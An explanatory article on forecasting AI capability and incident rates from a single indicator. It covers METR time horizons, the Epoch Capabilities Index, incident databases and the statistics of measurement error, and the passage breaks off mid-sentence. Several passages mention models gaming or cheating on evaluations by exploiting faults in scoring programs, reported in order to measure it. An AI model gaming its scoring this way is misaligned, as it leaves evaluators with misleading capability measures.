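# Forecasting later AI capability and incident rates from a single early indicator

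## What does it mean to forecast AI progress or incidents from one early indicator?

Forecasting from an early indicator means using one measurement to predict a related quantity that nobody has measured yet. Universities do this when they admit students based on exam scores, and doctors do it when they estimate stroke risk from blood pressure. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) do it to estimate how capable a new model is, how capable next year's models will be, or how often a system will harm people after its public release.

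The number in hand is the *indicator*, and the later quantity is the *outcome*. The *lead time* is the interval between the moment when the forecaster knows the indicator and the moment when anyone knows the outcome. It may be two weeks or three years. In its simplest form the forecast is a straight line:

outcome = a + b × indicator + residual

The forecaster collects past cases in which both the indicator and the outcome are known, and chooses a and b so that the line fits those cases as closely as possible, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared residuals. A residual is the actual outcome minus the outcome the line predicts. The slope b is the average change in the outcome when the indicator rises by one unit, and a is the outcome the line predicts when the indicator is zero. For a new case, the forecaster can compute a + b × indicator but cannot know the residual. The indicator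 also carries *measurement error*, the difference between the measured number and the true quantity it stands for.

### Three uses of one equation

Forecasters put this equation to three rather different uses, and success in one is weak evidence for success in another.

Forecasters sometimes want to replace a slow measurement with a fast one. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures the *time horizon* of AI models, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, a search for runs in which the model gamed the scoring, and a round of human review. This usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR does not measure every model. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had no published horizon. Epoch AI, a research organisation that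 collects data on AI, produces a general capability score with far less work, because it only combines existing test results. A forecaster can therefore estimate a missing horizon from the score. Here the model already exists, so the lead time is only the time the slower test would take.

Predicting how future models will perform from present ones is riskier. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, fits a straight line to the logarithm of models' time horizons against release date. It then extends the line to estimate when the horizon would reach a skilled worker's day (8 hours), week (40 hours), month (167 hours) and year (2,000 hours). Developers similarly train several small models to predict how a large one will perform. All such forecasts assume that whatever produced the past pattern will continue to produce it, which no measurement of today's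 models can confirm.

The remaining use is to forecast the later rate of harm from a count of early reports, or from the rate of bad behaviour in a test before release. The rate of harm depends on people as well as on the model. It is the number of incidents divided by the *exposure*, the amount of use over which incidents could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), slides for a May 2026 workshop at the US standards institute NIST, Sean McGregor, who co-wrote the editorial guide of a public incident database, urged his audience to build "nowcasting" measures. Nowcasting means estimating how much is happening now from reports that are still coming in.

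Using a single indicator saves money and time, but the shortage of data is at least as important a reason to do it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data, covers 26 AI models, which is too few to estimate the separate effects of ten indicators with much confidence. Different developers also run different tests, so requiring a full set of scores would exclude many of the models.

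### Benchmarks and the time horizon

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. A benchmark is good for comparing models only when their ability is in the middle range for its tasks, because models far below that range all score near 0% and models far above it all score near 100%. Once the leading models all score near the top, researchers call the benchmark saturated, and it is of little further use for forecasting.

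The time horizon was a response to this problem. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled software tasks of very different lengths. In one very short task, the solver picks out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. A bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each. For the rest it relies on estimates. The models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve for each model:

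probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are properties of the model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the *50% time horizon*. The *80% time horizon* is the shorter task length at which the curve gives a probability of 80%. METR (2026) gives it as h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of thirty minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

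The hours in a time horizon are human hours, and models are usually several times faster, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work unattended for two hours. Nor does the model have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks are also mostly software tasks with clear success criteria. Because too few of them were long, METR warned in 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable. It returned to the problem that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains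 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) addresses saturation in another way, by combining many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one score per model. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had taken different exams. A score of 70% is ambiguous alone, because the student may be strong or the exam easy. The solution is to estimate every student's ability and every exam's difficulty together, from the whole table of results.

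For AI models, Epoch AI's *Methodology* writes the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is a slope that determines how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that moves from an ECI of 140 to 150 should climb from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

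Models with scores on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks into a single scale. Suppose models A and B both have scores on an old benchmark, and B and C both have scores on a new one. B's two scores help to place the new benchmark relative to the old, and with enough such links A and C can be compared even though they never took the same test. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and reports a mean and a 90% interval for every other model relative to those two.

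Nguyen and Fithian contrast the ECI with METR's time horizon. The time horizon has an interpretable unit because it ties capability to something outside the test, the time humans take to do tasks. The ECI isn't tied to human time, so it lacks that unit but can draw on many more benchmarks.

To convert an index score into a time horizon, a forecaster needs the line from the beginning of this section. Time horizons run from two seconds for GPT-2 to many hours, so forecasters usually predict the logarithm of the horizon, which rises by the same amount with each doubling. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling. The slope b is therefore about 0.2 doublings per point, and a model 10 points ahead of another should have about four times its horizon. Forecasters still use this rule, though Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues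 that the resulting horizon is a poor guide to the length of real research tasks that models complete.

### Public incident databases

Harm has no equivalent of a benchmark score, but there are public records of incidents, and the AI Incident Database is among the largest. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. A *report* is a source document, such as a news article, and one incident may have several reports. A lawsuit over an event already in the database therefore adds a report but not an incident. Anyone who forecasts from this data needs to know whether they are counting incidents or reports.

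How events enter the database matters even more. American airlines must by law report accidents to the aviation regulator, but no such duty covered AI when the AI Incident Database began. Its editors built it from cases that had drawn press or research coverage, so the database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes the contents as representative of "public incidents" only. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that such databases lack aviation's investigators and depend mainly on media reports. A rise in the count may therefore reflect more harm, more use of AI or more journalists covering it, and it is impossible to tell which from the count alone. The database also doesn't measure exposure, meaning how much AI is used, so it supplies at best the numerator of an incident rate.

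Definitions of an incident also differ. Suppose a bank clerk stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster who is using a cloned voice. Atherton and McGregor count that as a near harm, and therefore as an incident. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has a separate category, the hazard, for events that could plausibly lead to an incident, and the clerk's case seems to belong there. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025.

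### Why a good fit is not yet a good forecast

The *correlation* between indicator and outcome, written r, runs from −1 to +1 and expresses how closely the cases lie to a straight line. Its square is the usual summary of a fitted line, and one can also write it as

R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared deviations of the outcome from its mean)

An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and an R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average every time. On cases not used in the fitting, R² can fall below zero, which means the average would have been a better guess.

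In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a line relating log time horizons to capability scores on about 60% of the models and checked it on the other 40%, obtaining an R² of 0.85. A single mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, gave 0.97, but on only about ten models, and they warn that high correlations are easy to get with few data points.

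Even a genuine R² of 0.85 allows large misses. Suppose the horizons in a group of models have a standard deviation of three doublings, so that the variance is 9. The line leaves 15% of this unexplained, or 1.35, and the typical miss is the square root of that, about 1.16 doublings. If the misses follow a bell curve, 95% of them fall within about 2.3 doublings, so a forecast of four hours has a range from about 50 minutes to 19 hours. R² also depends on how widely the horizons in the group vary. If we keep only the newest models, with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, and the line and the size of its misses stay the same, R² falls to 1 − 1.35/2.25, or 0.40. The forecasts are as accurate as before, but R² is lower because it compares the same misses with a smaller spread.

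A range like the one from 50 minutes to 19 hours is what a forecaster should report. A *prediction interval* is the range in which a single new outcome should fall with a stated probability. For a straight line with well-behaved residuals it is

forecast ± k × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where s is the standard deviation of the residuals, n the number of past cases, x the new indicator, x̄ the average of the past ones, and k a multiplier of about 2 for 95%. The 1 under the root stands for the new case's own residual. The other terms stand for doubt about where the line runs, and they grow as x moves away from past experience. Published bands often cover only this second doubt. *The Customer Is the Builder* draws its bands by refitting the trend to 10,000 resamples of the models, which shows how far the line might shift. A single future model could still land well outside.

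The formula also assumes that the new case follows the old line, which no statistic computed from past data can guarantee. Ho and colleagues chose their 40% at random, so many of the test models fell between fitted models in ability, whereas the next frontier model will be above them all. A *backtest* is closer to real forecasting because it uses only the data available at an earlier date and compares the forecast with what followed. Backtesting the ECI takes some care, because Epoch AI refits all scores jointly as results arrive, and today's score for an old model already reflects later results.

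### The baselines

A forecast's small error is impressive only if a simpler method would have made a larger one. The simplest method is *no change*, which predicts that the next value will equal the last. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, cites research across several businesses in which half of the forecasts were no more accurate than this method.

For AI capability, which has risen steeply, the more demanding baseline is the *past trend*. Kwa and colleagues fitted

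log(time horizon) = α + β × release date

and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Suppose the best model today has a horizon of two hours and the question is where the frontier will be in 178 days. No change gives two hours, the longer trend about 3 hours 40 minutes, and the recent trend eight hours. The past trend is thus a family of baselines, and a forecaster should fix the starting year before seeing the result.

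This release-date baseline is hard for the ECI to beat. Capability scores and time horizons have both risen year after year, and any two quantities that rise together will correlate, even if knowing one doesn't help predict the other once the date is known. To be useful here, the ECI has to predict a model's time horizon better than the model's release date does.

For incidents, the no-change baseline carries last quarter's rate forward, and the past-trend baseline assumes that growth continues at its recent pace. Without a record of exposure, both are baselines only for the number of reports, not for the incident rate. A newly released model has no record of its own, so the natural baseline is the incident rate of the model it replaces.

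## What does measurement error in the indicator do to the forecast?

Random error in an indicator makes the fitted line flatter than the true relationship, while random error in the outcome does not. Errors in the indicator average out to zero, but they also spread its values further apart, which reduces the fitted slope. According to *Random measurement error and regression dilution bias*, many people assume that random errors have no effect on the slope because they average out.

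### Why the slope shrinks

Suppose each AI model has a true capability T, and the forecaster sees only a measured score W:

W = T + e

Here e is random error with a mean of zero. Suppose also that the outcome Y follows a straight line in the true capability:

Y = a + b × T + u

where u stands for everything else that affects the outcome. The derivation requires e to be independent of both T and u, which statisticians call *classical error*.

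The forecaster has to regress Y on W, because T is unknown. With enough cases, the least-squares slope equals the covariance of W and Y (a measure of how far they vary together) divided by the variance of W. The error has nothing to do with Y, so it contributes nothing to the covariance:

cov(W, Y) = cov(T + e, a + bT + u) = b × var(T)

It does contribute to the variance:

var(W) = var(T) + var(e)

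Dividing the first by the second gives

fitted slope = λ × b, where λ = var(T) / (var(T) + var(e))

The fraction λ is the *reliability ratio*, the share of the indicator's variance that is true variation. The flattening caused by measurement error is called *attenuation*. Ting (2025) explains in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* that error spreads the data points horizontally but not vertically, which makes the best-fit line shallower. The slope shrinks by 1% if the standard deviation of the error is a tenth of the true standard deviation, by 10% if it is a third, and by half if the two are equal.

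Neither more data nor a more flexible model corrects the flattening. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) explain in *Reflection on modern methods* that a larger sample only brings the estimate closer to the flattened value. Ting trained a neural network with over 4,000 parameters on 1,000 noisy examples of the line y = 2x, and its predictions were flattened by the same factor as those of an ordinary straight-line fit.

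The reliability ratio depends on the group being measured as well as the indicator, since var(T) is a property of the group. *Metabolic Factors Associated with Risk of Renal Cell Carcinoma* used repeated examinations of 133,820 people to estimate a ratio of 0.90 for body mass index, 0.53 for systolic blood pressure and 0.28 for the logarithm of blood glucose. A group with more varied blood pressures would have a higher ratio with the same instruments. A capability score with an error of 2 points has a λ of 0.98 among models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, perhaps several years of releases, but a λ of 0.5 among models of similar capability, whose standard deviation is 2 points.

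If the error is in the outcome instead, the forecaster records Y + v, where v is random and independent of W. The error changes neither the covariance of W with the outcome nor the variance of W, so the slope stays the same, but the scatter around the line grows. If the residuals had a standard deviation of 1 doubling and the time-horizon test adds error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the new standard deviation is √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12 doublings. The prediction interval must widen accordingly to cover the horizon that METR will publish, though an interval for the true horizon could stay narrower.

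Measurement error in either the indicator or the outcome lowers R². Classical error in the indicator multiplies R² by the indicator's reliability, λ, so a true R² of 0.90 falls to 0.72 when λ is 0.8. A low R² may mean that the indicator is noisy, even if true capability predicts the outcome very well.

### A worked example

Take a group of frontier models whose true capability scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, measured with an error of 2 points. The variances are 16 and 4, so

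λ = 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8

If each point of true score corresponds to 0.20 doublings of the time horizon, the regression on measured scores will have a slope of 0.8 × 0.20, or 0.16.

A new model scores 10 points above the group's mean, and the fitted line gives it a horizon 1.6 doublings above the average model's. A forecaster might mistakenly correct the slope for attenuation first and multiply the 10 points by 0.20, which gives 2.0 doublings. If the average model has a horizon of two hours, the fitted line gives a forecast of about six hours and the corrected slope gives eight.

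Six hours is the better forecast, because a model that scores 10 points above the mean is probably not 10 points better than the mean. Its score could come from a true lead of 6 points and 4 points of good luck, or from a true lead of 14 points and 4 points of bad luck. The two errors are equally likely. But if true capabilities follow a bell curve, models with a true lead of 6 points are about 150 times as common as models with a true lead of 14. Averaging over all the possibilities gives

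expected true lead = λ × measured lead = 0.8 × 10 = 8 points

and 8 points at 0.20 doublings each come to 1.6. The flattened slope has already discounted the score for luck. The forecast of 2.0 combines a slope meant for true points with a score that still contains the error.

The error also leaves the model's true lead uncertain. Given the score, the true lead has a variance of (1 − λ) × 16 = 3.2, or a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, which equals 0.36 doublings. If the horizon would typically miss the line by 1 doubling even with perfect scores, this uncertainty raises the typical miss only to about 1.06 doublings. In this example, using the wrong slope hurts the forecast more than the noise itself.

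### Estimating a slope and making a forecast

The corrected slope, 0.20, is the right one for predicting the effect of a real change in capability. If a developer has a training method that truly raises capability by 10 points, the expected gain in the time horizon is 2.0 doublings, provided that the relationship is causal. The 10 points are a real change, so there is no measurement error to discount. An epidemiologist who asks how a drug that lowers blood pressure would affect the risk of stroke needs the corrected slope for the same reason. Much of the literature on attenuation addresses questions of this kind, which is why it treats the flattened slope as a bias to remove.

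A forecaster who holds a measured score and wants the expected outcome needs the slope on measured scores. The uncorrected regression estimates exactly that slope, so the forecasts are right on average if the new model comes from the same population and someone measures it in the same way. (For any particular score, this also requires the average outcome to follow a straight line in the measured score, as it does when both the true values and the errors follow bell curves.)

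Ting argues that statistical models fitted to noisy inputs predict high values too low and low values too high, which is true when cases are grouped by their true values. In one of his simulations, a star with a tenth of the average metal content could appear to have about a third of the average. Similarly, AI models that truly lead by 10 points also score 10 points above the mean on average, so the fitted line gives them 1.6 doublings when they really have 2.0. But AI models that score 10 points above the mean have a true lead of 8 points on average, and for them 1.6 is right. A forecaster can only sort AI models by their scores, so grouping by score is the relevant comparison for a forecast.

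The first comparison still matters to anyone who cannot miss an exceptional model. A company that applies extra safeguards to models with long horizons will miss some of those models if it acts only on the central forecast. It would do better to act on the upper end of the prediction interval, or to lower its threshold, than to use a slope that makes the average forecast wrong.

### When the error or the population changes

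The guarantee for the uncorrected line no longer holds if the new case's score is more or less noisy than the old ones, or if the case comes from a different population. Medical statisticians have studied changes in measurement most closely, because doctors routinely apply risk models outside the clinical study that produced them. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* calls such differences in measurement *predictor measurement heterogeneity* when they affect a model's performance.

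One equation for heart disease risk, for instance, came from a trial that averaged six blood pressure readings for each patient, whereas a clinic usually takes one. If a single reading has a reliability of 0.53 and the errors are independent, the average of six has a reliability of about 0.87. The slope on single readings should then be about 0.6 times the slope from the trial, so the equation overstates how much the clinic's patients differ in risk.

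Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated 432 combinations of measurement error when a model is fitted and when it is used. They fitted models for a yes-or-no outcome to 2,000 cases and applied them to 2,000 new ones, repeating the second step 10,000 times per combination. They judged the forecasts by the *calibration slope*, which comes from regressing actual outcomes on the model's predictions. The ideal slope is 1; a lower slope means the forecasts are too extreme, and a higher one means they are too close to the average.

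Luijken and colleagues found that with one predictor, the calibration slope was 1.00 however noisy the predictor, as long as the error was the same when the model was fitted and when it was applied to new data. When the new measurements had more random error, the median slope was 0.38, and when they had less, it was 3.11. They concluded that the change in measurement causes the miscalibration, not the error itself. The changes they studied were large, with the standard deviation of the error ranging from half to twice that of the true values. Small differences between tests are unlikely to produce effects of this size.

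Better measurement can improve how a model ranks cases while making its predicted probabilities less well calibrated. In the runs with more precise new measurements, the chance that the model ranked a random case with the outcome above a random case without it rose from 66% to 75%, but the predicted probabilities were much too close together. A forecaster who checks only the ranking, or only the correlation, would miss this problem.

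The effect also appears with real instruments. Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020), in *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*, found calibration slopes between 0.50 and 1.67 across nine clinical examples. Pajouheshnia, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *How variation in predictor measurement affects the discriminative ability and transportability*, studied the same obstacle to using a model in a new setting.

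The table uses a straight-line forecast and the earlier example of a model that scores 10 points above the old group's mean. The old line gives 1.6 doublings in every case, but the right answer depends on what has changed.

| What changes for the new model | New λ | Right forecast (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Error rises from 2 points to 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Error falls to zero | 1.0 | 2.0 |
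| True standard deviation falls from 4 points to 2, same mean | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Mean of the population rises by 8 points, same spread | 0.8 | 1.92 |

The last row matters most for forecasts of AI progress. If the new model belongs to a generation that is on average 8 points better than the old group, its score is only 2 points above its own generation's mean. Its expected true lead over the old group is therefore 8 + 0.8 × 2, or 9.6 points, and its horizon should be 1.92 doublings longer. The old line's forecast is too low because it treats too much of this lead as luck. However, the forecaster has to decide which population the new model belongs to before the rest of that population exists.

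The amount of error can also change even if the test stays the same, as when models approach a benchmark's ceiling. If WeirdML were the only evidence, a drop from 50% to 49% would lower the estimated capability by half a point, while a drop from 98% to 97% would lower it by about 5 points. A strong new model may therefore have a much noisier capability estimate than the weaker models used to fit the line. Early incident rates have a similar problem. If incidents occur independently, a rate based on one million conversations has twice the random error of a rate based on four million, so a line fitted to widely used products will be too steep for a newly launched one.

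### Errors that do not fit the classical pattern

Not all error flattens the slope. In 1950 the statistician Joseph Berkson described a case in which the true value scatters around the recorded one:

T = W + e, with e independent of W

*Berkson error* occurs when researchers assign everyone in a group the same value, such as the average air pollution of a district. An AI forecaster does something similar by giving every fine-tuned version of a model the original's score, provided the versions average out to that score. If W is the assigned score, Y is the outcome and b is the true slope of a straight-line relationship, then cov(W, Y) = b × var(W). The regression slope, cov(W, Y) / var(W), is therefore exactly b, so the error adds scatter to the outcome but causes no attenuation. Regression calibration, a correction method described later, turns classical error into Berkson error.

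*Systematic error* pushes scores in a consistent direction. We can write it as

W = ψ + θ × T + e

where ψ is a constant shift and θ stretches or compresses the scale. Luijken and colleagues give the example of a clinic that replaces its glucose monitor with another manufacturer's, which reads differently by a constant amount, and of heavier people who under-report their weight by more than lighter people do. If ψ and θ stay the same, the fitted line absorbs them. An index that halves all differences between models, with no random error, simply has a slope of 0.40 per measured point instead of 0.20, and its forecasts are correct.

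A shift that affects only the new cases biases the forecast. Suppose developers' training data starts to include benchmark answers, which raises new models' scores by 3 points without making them more capable. The line with a slope of 0.16 would then overstate their horizons by 0.48 doublings, or about 40%. In the simulations by Luijken and colleagues, a constant shift in the new data made the predicted risks too high on average but barely changed the calibration slope or the ranking. A forecaster can detect such a shift only by comparing the average forecast with the average outcome.

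*Differential error* depends on the outcome, and it can occur even when the indicator is measured before the outcome. Van Smeden and colleagues cite people with a strong family history of a disease, who may recall that history more accurately and are also more likely to develop the disease. The AI equivalent would be a developer who works harder to get good benchmark results from the models it expects to excel at long tasks. Differential error can cause bias in either direction.

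Errors that the indicator and the outcome share are particularly deceptive, because they can make a mediocre indicator look good. Suppose the software that lets models use tools works badly with one company's models, and lowers both their capability scores and their measured time horizons. If v is the error in the measured horizon, the fitted slope becomes

(b × var(T) + cov(e, v)) / (var(T) + var(e))

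If v has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings and the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, their covariance is 0.8 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.8. The slope is then (3.2 + 0.8) / 20 = 0.20, so attenuation seems to have vanished. For a model that scores 10 points above the mean, the line now gives a horizon 2.0 doublings above average. This is a good forecast of the *measured* horizon as long as the shared fault persists, but the true horizon is still only 1.6 doublings above average.

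In health research, collecting self-reported exposures and outcomes with one questionnaire can have the same effect. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists this as an exception to the rule that error biases estimates towards zero. The best protection is an outcome that depends on different software and tasks, and preferably different people, from the indicator.

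### Curved relationships

Attenuation is worse when the true relationship bends. Suppose the outcome depends on T², with T and W both measured from the mean and both following bell curves. The expected value of T² given the measured score is

λ² × W² + (1 − λ) × var(T)

Measurement error multiplies the curvature by λ², which is 0.64 in the running example, and raises the whole prediction by a constant. With enough error in the predictor, the bend is no longer visible, as van Smeden and colleagues illustrate with data from a clean parabola. A forecaster who plots noisy scores against horizons and sees a straight line therefore can't rule out that the relationship steepens at the top of the range, where the next models will be.

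Models for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a release causes a serious incident, are also curved. For these models, *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* reports that λ only approximates the flattening, and does so when the effect is modest, the error is small, or both.

If the misses in doublings follow a bell curve, converting a forecast of 1.6 doublings into hours gives the median horizon, about three times the average model's. With a typical miss of 1.06 doublings, the mean horizon in hours is about 30% higher than the median, because a miss on the high side is much larger in hours than a miss of the same number of doublings on the low side. The forecaster should say whether the forecast is a median or a mean.

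### The record-holder

People usually want forecasts for the top-scoring model, and a model is more likely to score highest if its measurement error is positive. Its score will therefore tend to be lower on a second test, even if the model hasn't changed, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

If 20 models are drawn from the group in the worked example, the highest measured score will be about 8.4 points above the mean on average. The top scorer's true lead will average only 0.8 × 8.4, or about 6.7 points, and the rest is measurement error. The model that is truly best leads by about 7.5 points on average, more than the top scorer does, because the two are sometimes different models. Error accounts for much more of the measured lead when the models' true scores are closer together. With a true standard deviation of 1 point and the same error of 2, λ is 0.2, and four fifths of the top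 scorer's measured lead is error on average.

van Smeden and colleagues describe a similar effect in research, where keeping only the statistically significant results from noisy data leads to large overestimates. Forecasters may do this when they try many benchmarks and keep the one that happened to correlate best with the time horizon.

Choosing the top model does not by itself make the uncorrected line's forecast wrong. The line gives that model 0.16 × 8.4, or about 1.3 doublings, which equals 0.20 times its expected true lead. The discount for luck depends on the score and the population, and it is the same whether the forecaster picked the model for its score or at random. Multiplying the record score by 0.20 without this discount gives 1.7 doublings, which is too high.

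Selecting the best of several *measurements* of a single model biases the forecast upward. Suppose the old scores each came from one test run, but a developer runs its new model five times and publishes the highest result. With an independent error of 2 points per run, the published score is too high by about 2.3 points on average. The fitted line accounts only for the random error in a single run, so the forecast is about 0.37 doublings too high, and the horizon in hours is about 29% too long.

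## How large is the measurement error in today's capability measures?

The examples so far used an assumed error of 2 points in a capability score and half a doubling in a time horizon. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the real error is smaller, roughly 1.5 points for the leading models of 2026. For the time horizon, it is larger, almost a full doubling for the model with the longest horizon METR had measured by March 2026. Much of the time horizon's error comes from the choice of tasks. Every model is tested on the same tasks, so averaging over models does not remove this part of the error.

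### Why the time horizon is least certain at the top

METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, which spans 3.7 doublings. If we treat this as a 95% interval around a bell curve, the standard deviation is 0.95 doublings. But the actual interval isn't symmetric, since it extends 1.3 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above it.

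The interval is wide because METR's suite contains too few tasks that such a model fails. To find the task length at which success drops to 50%, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, and the longest in the suite take humans about 30 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker, who thought adding or removing a single task could move an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

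Short tasks add little information about a model's time horizon. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* gives Opus 4.6's success rate as 98% on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes, and 94% on tasks between 16 minutes and about an hour. Under METR's curve, the information one attempt gives about the horizon is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 at even odds but only 0.02 at 98%, so the 82 short tasks give about as much information as six tasks at even odds, and even that assumes we already know the slope of the curve. Repeated runs of a task also add less information than the same number of independent runs would. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of runs by one model on one task ended in all successes or all failures, whereas Nguyen and Fithian calculate that about 60% would have if the runs were independent.

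The upper end of such an interval therefore depends more on the task suite than on the model. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the older suite, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR did not think the upper figure reflected the model's real ability, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. The point estimate can be just as sensitive to the choice of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well an OpenAI model answers without first writing out its reasoning, on a different set of tasks. The estimate was 150 minutes, but adding ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, with an assumed score of zero on each, cut it to about 19 minutes.

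### How long the tasks really take

METR's published intervals treat the human time for each task as exact, but for 29% of the tasks it is an expert's estimate, because METR had no usable timed attempts. To measure the errors, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares different people's times on the same task, and estimates with the times people later achieved. About 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's typical time, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. The standard deviation is about 1.1 doublings for one attempt and 1.5 for an estimate. With four successful attempts, the first figure would fall to about 0.6.

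METR's success curve plots a model's success rate against the time humans take to complete each task. Random error in those times flattens the curve, for the same reason that error in an indicator flattens a forecasting line. This mainly shortens the estimated 80% horizon. If the true slope β is 1 and the fitted slope is 0.8, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours appears to have an 80% horizon of 21 minutes instead of 30. METR thinks the published 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer.

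For the strongest models, the 50% horizon is probably too long as well, because the longest recorded task times are likely to be overestimates, just as a record score is likely to include some luck. METR tried to measure the effect by adding more noise to the human times, recording how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% but made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. The extrapolation is shaky because when METR added as much noise as it believed the times already contained, the effect on horizons ranged from no change to an increase of 150%.

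Other errors in the human times do not average out across tasks. METR's paid testers know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day, which makes the times too long for an experienced employee. But METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

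### Choices in the analysis

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about 0.3 doublings. The penalty had tended to shorten the horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, exaggerating the difference between them. A line fitted to the old values needs to be refitted before its forecasts are compared with the corrected ones.

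Occasional failures on very easy tasks can also distort the result by raising the measured horizon. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower. Because there are no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end, the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

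The table collects METR's alternative estimates for this one model.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| Estimated correction for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

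Excluding the public tasks lowers the estimate so much because Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on a few machine-learning engineering tasks whose details are public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. All of these values lie within the published interval but below the central estimate of 12 hours, so it is hard to treat the error as symmetrical around that estimate.

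METR also has to decide how to score runs in which a model cheats, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. Suppose a model succeeds in five of ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, but cheats in two of the five. Its success rate is 50% if the cheating counts as success, 30% if it counts as failure, and 37.5% if METR discards those runs. With a slope of 1 and no other data, the horizons would be 8, 3.4 and 4.8 hours respectively. More runs would not settle which is right, because the three scoring rules measure different things. A forecast of a horizon should therefore state which rule it uses.

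### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models in METR's public data. They replaced the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a *spline*, a smooth curve that can bend where the data require it:

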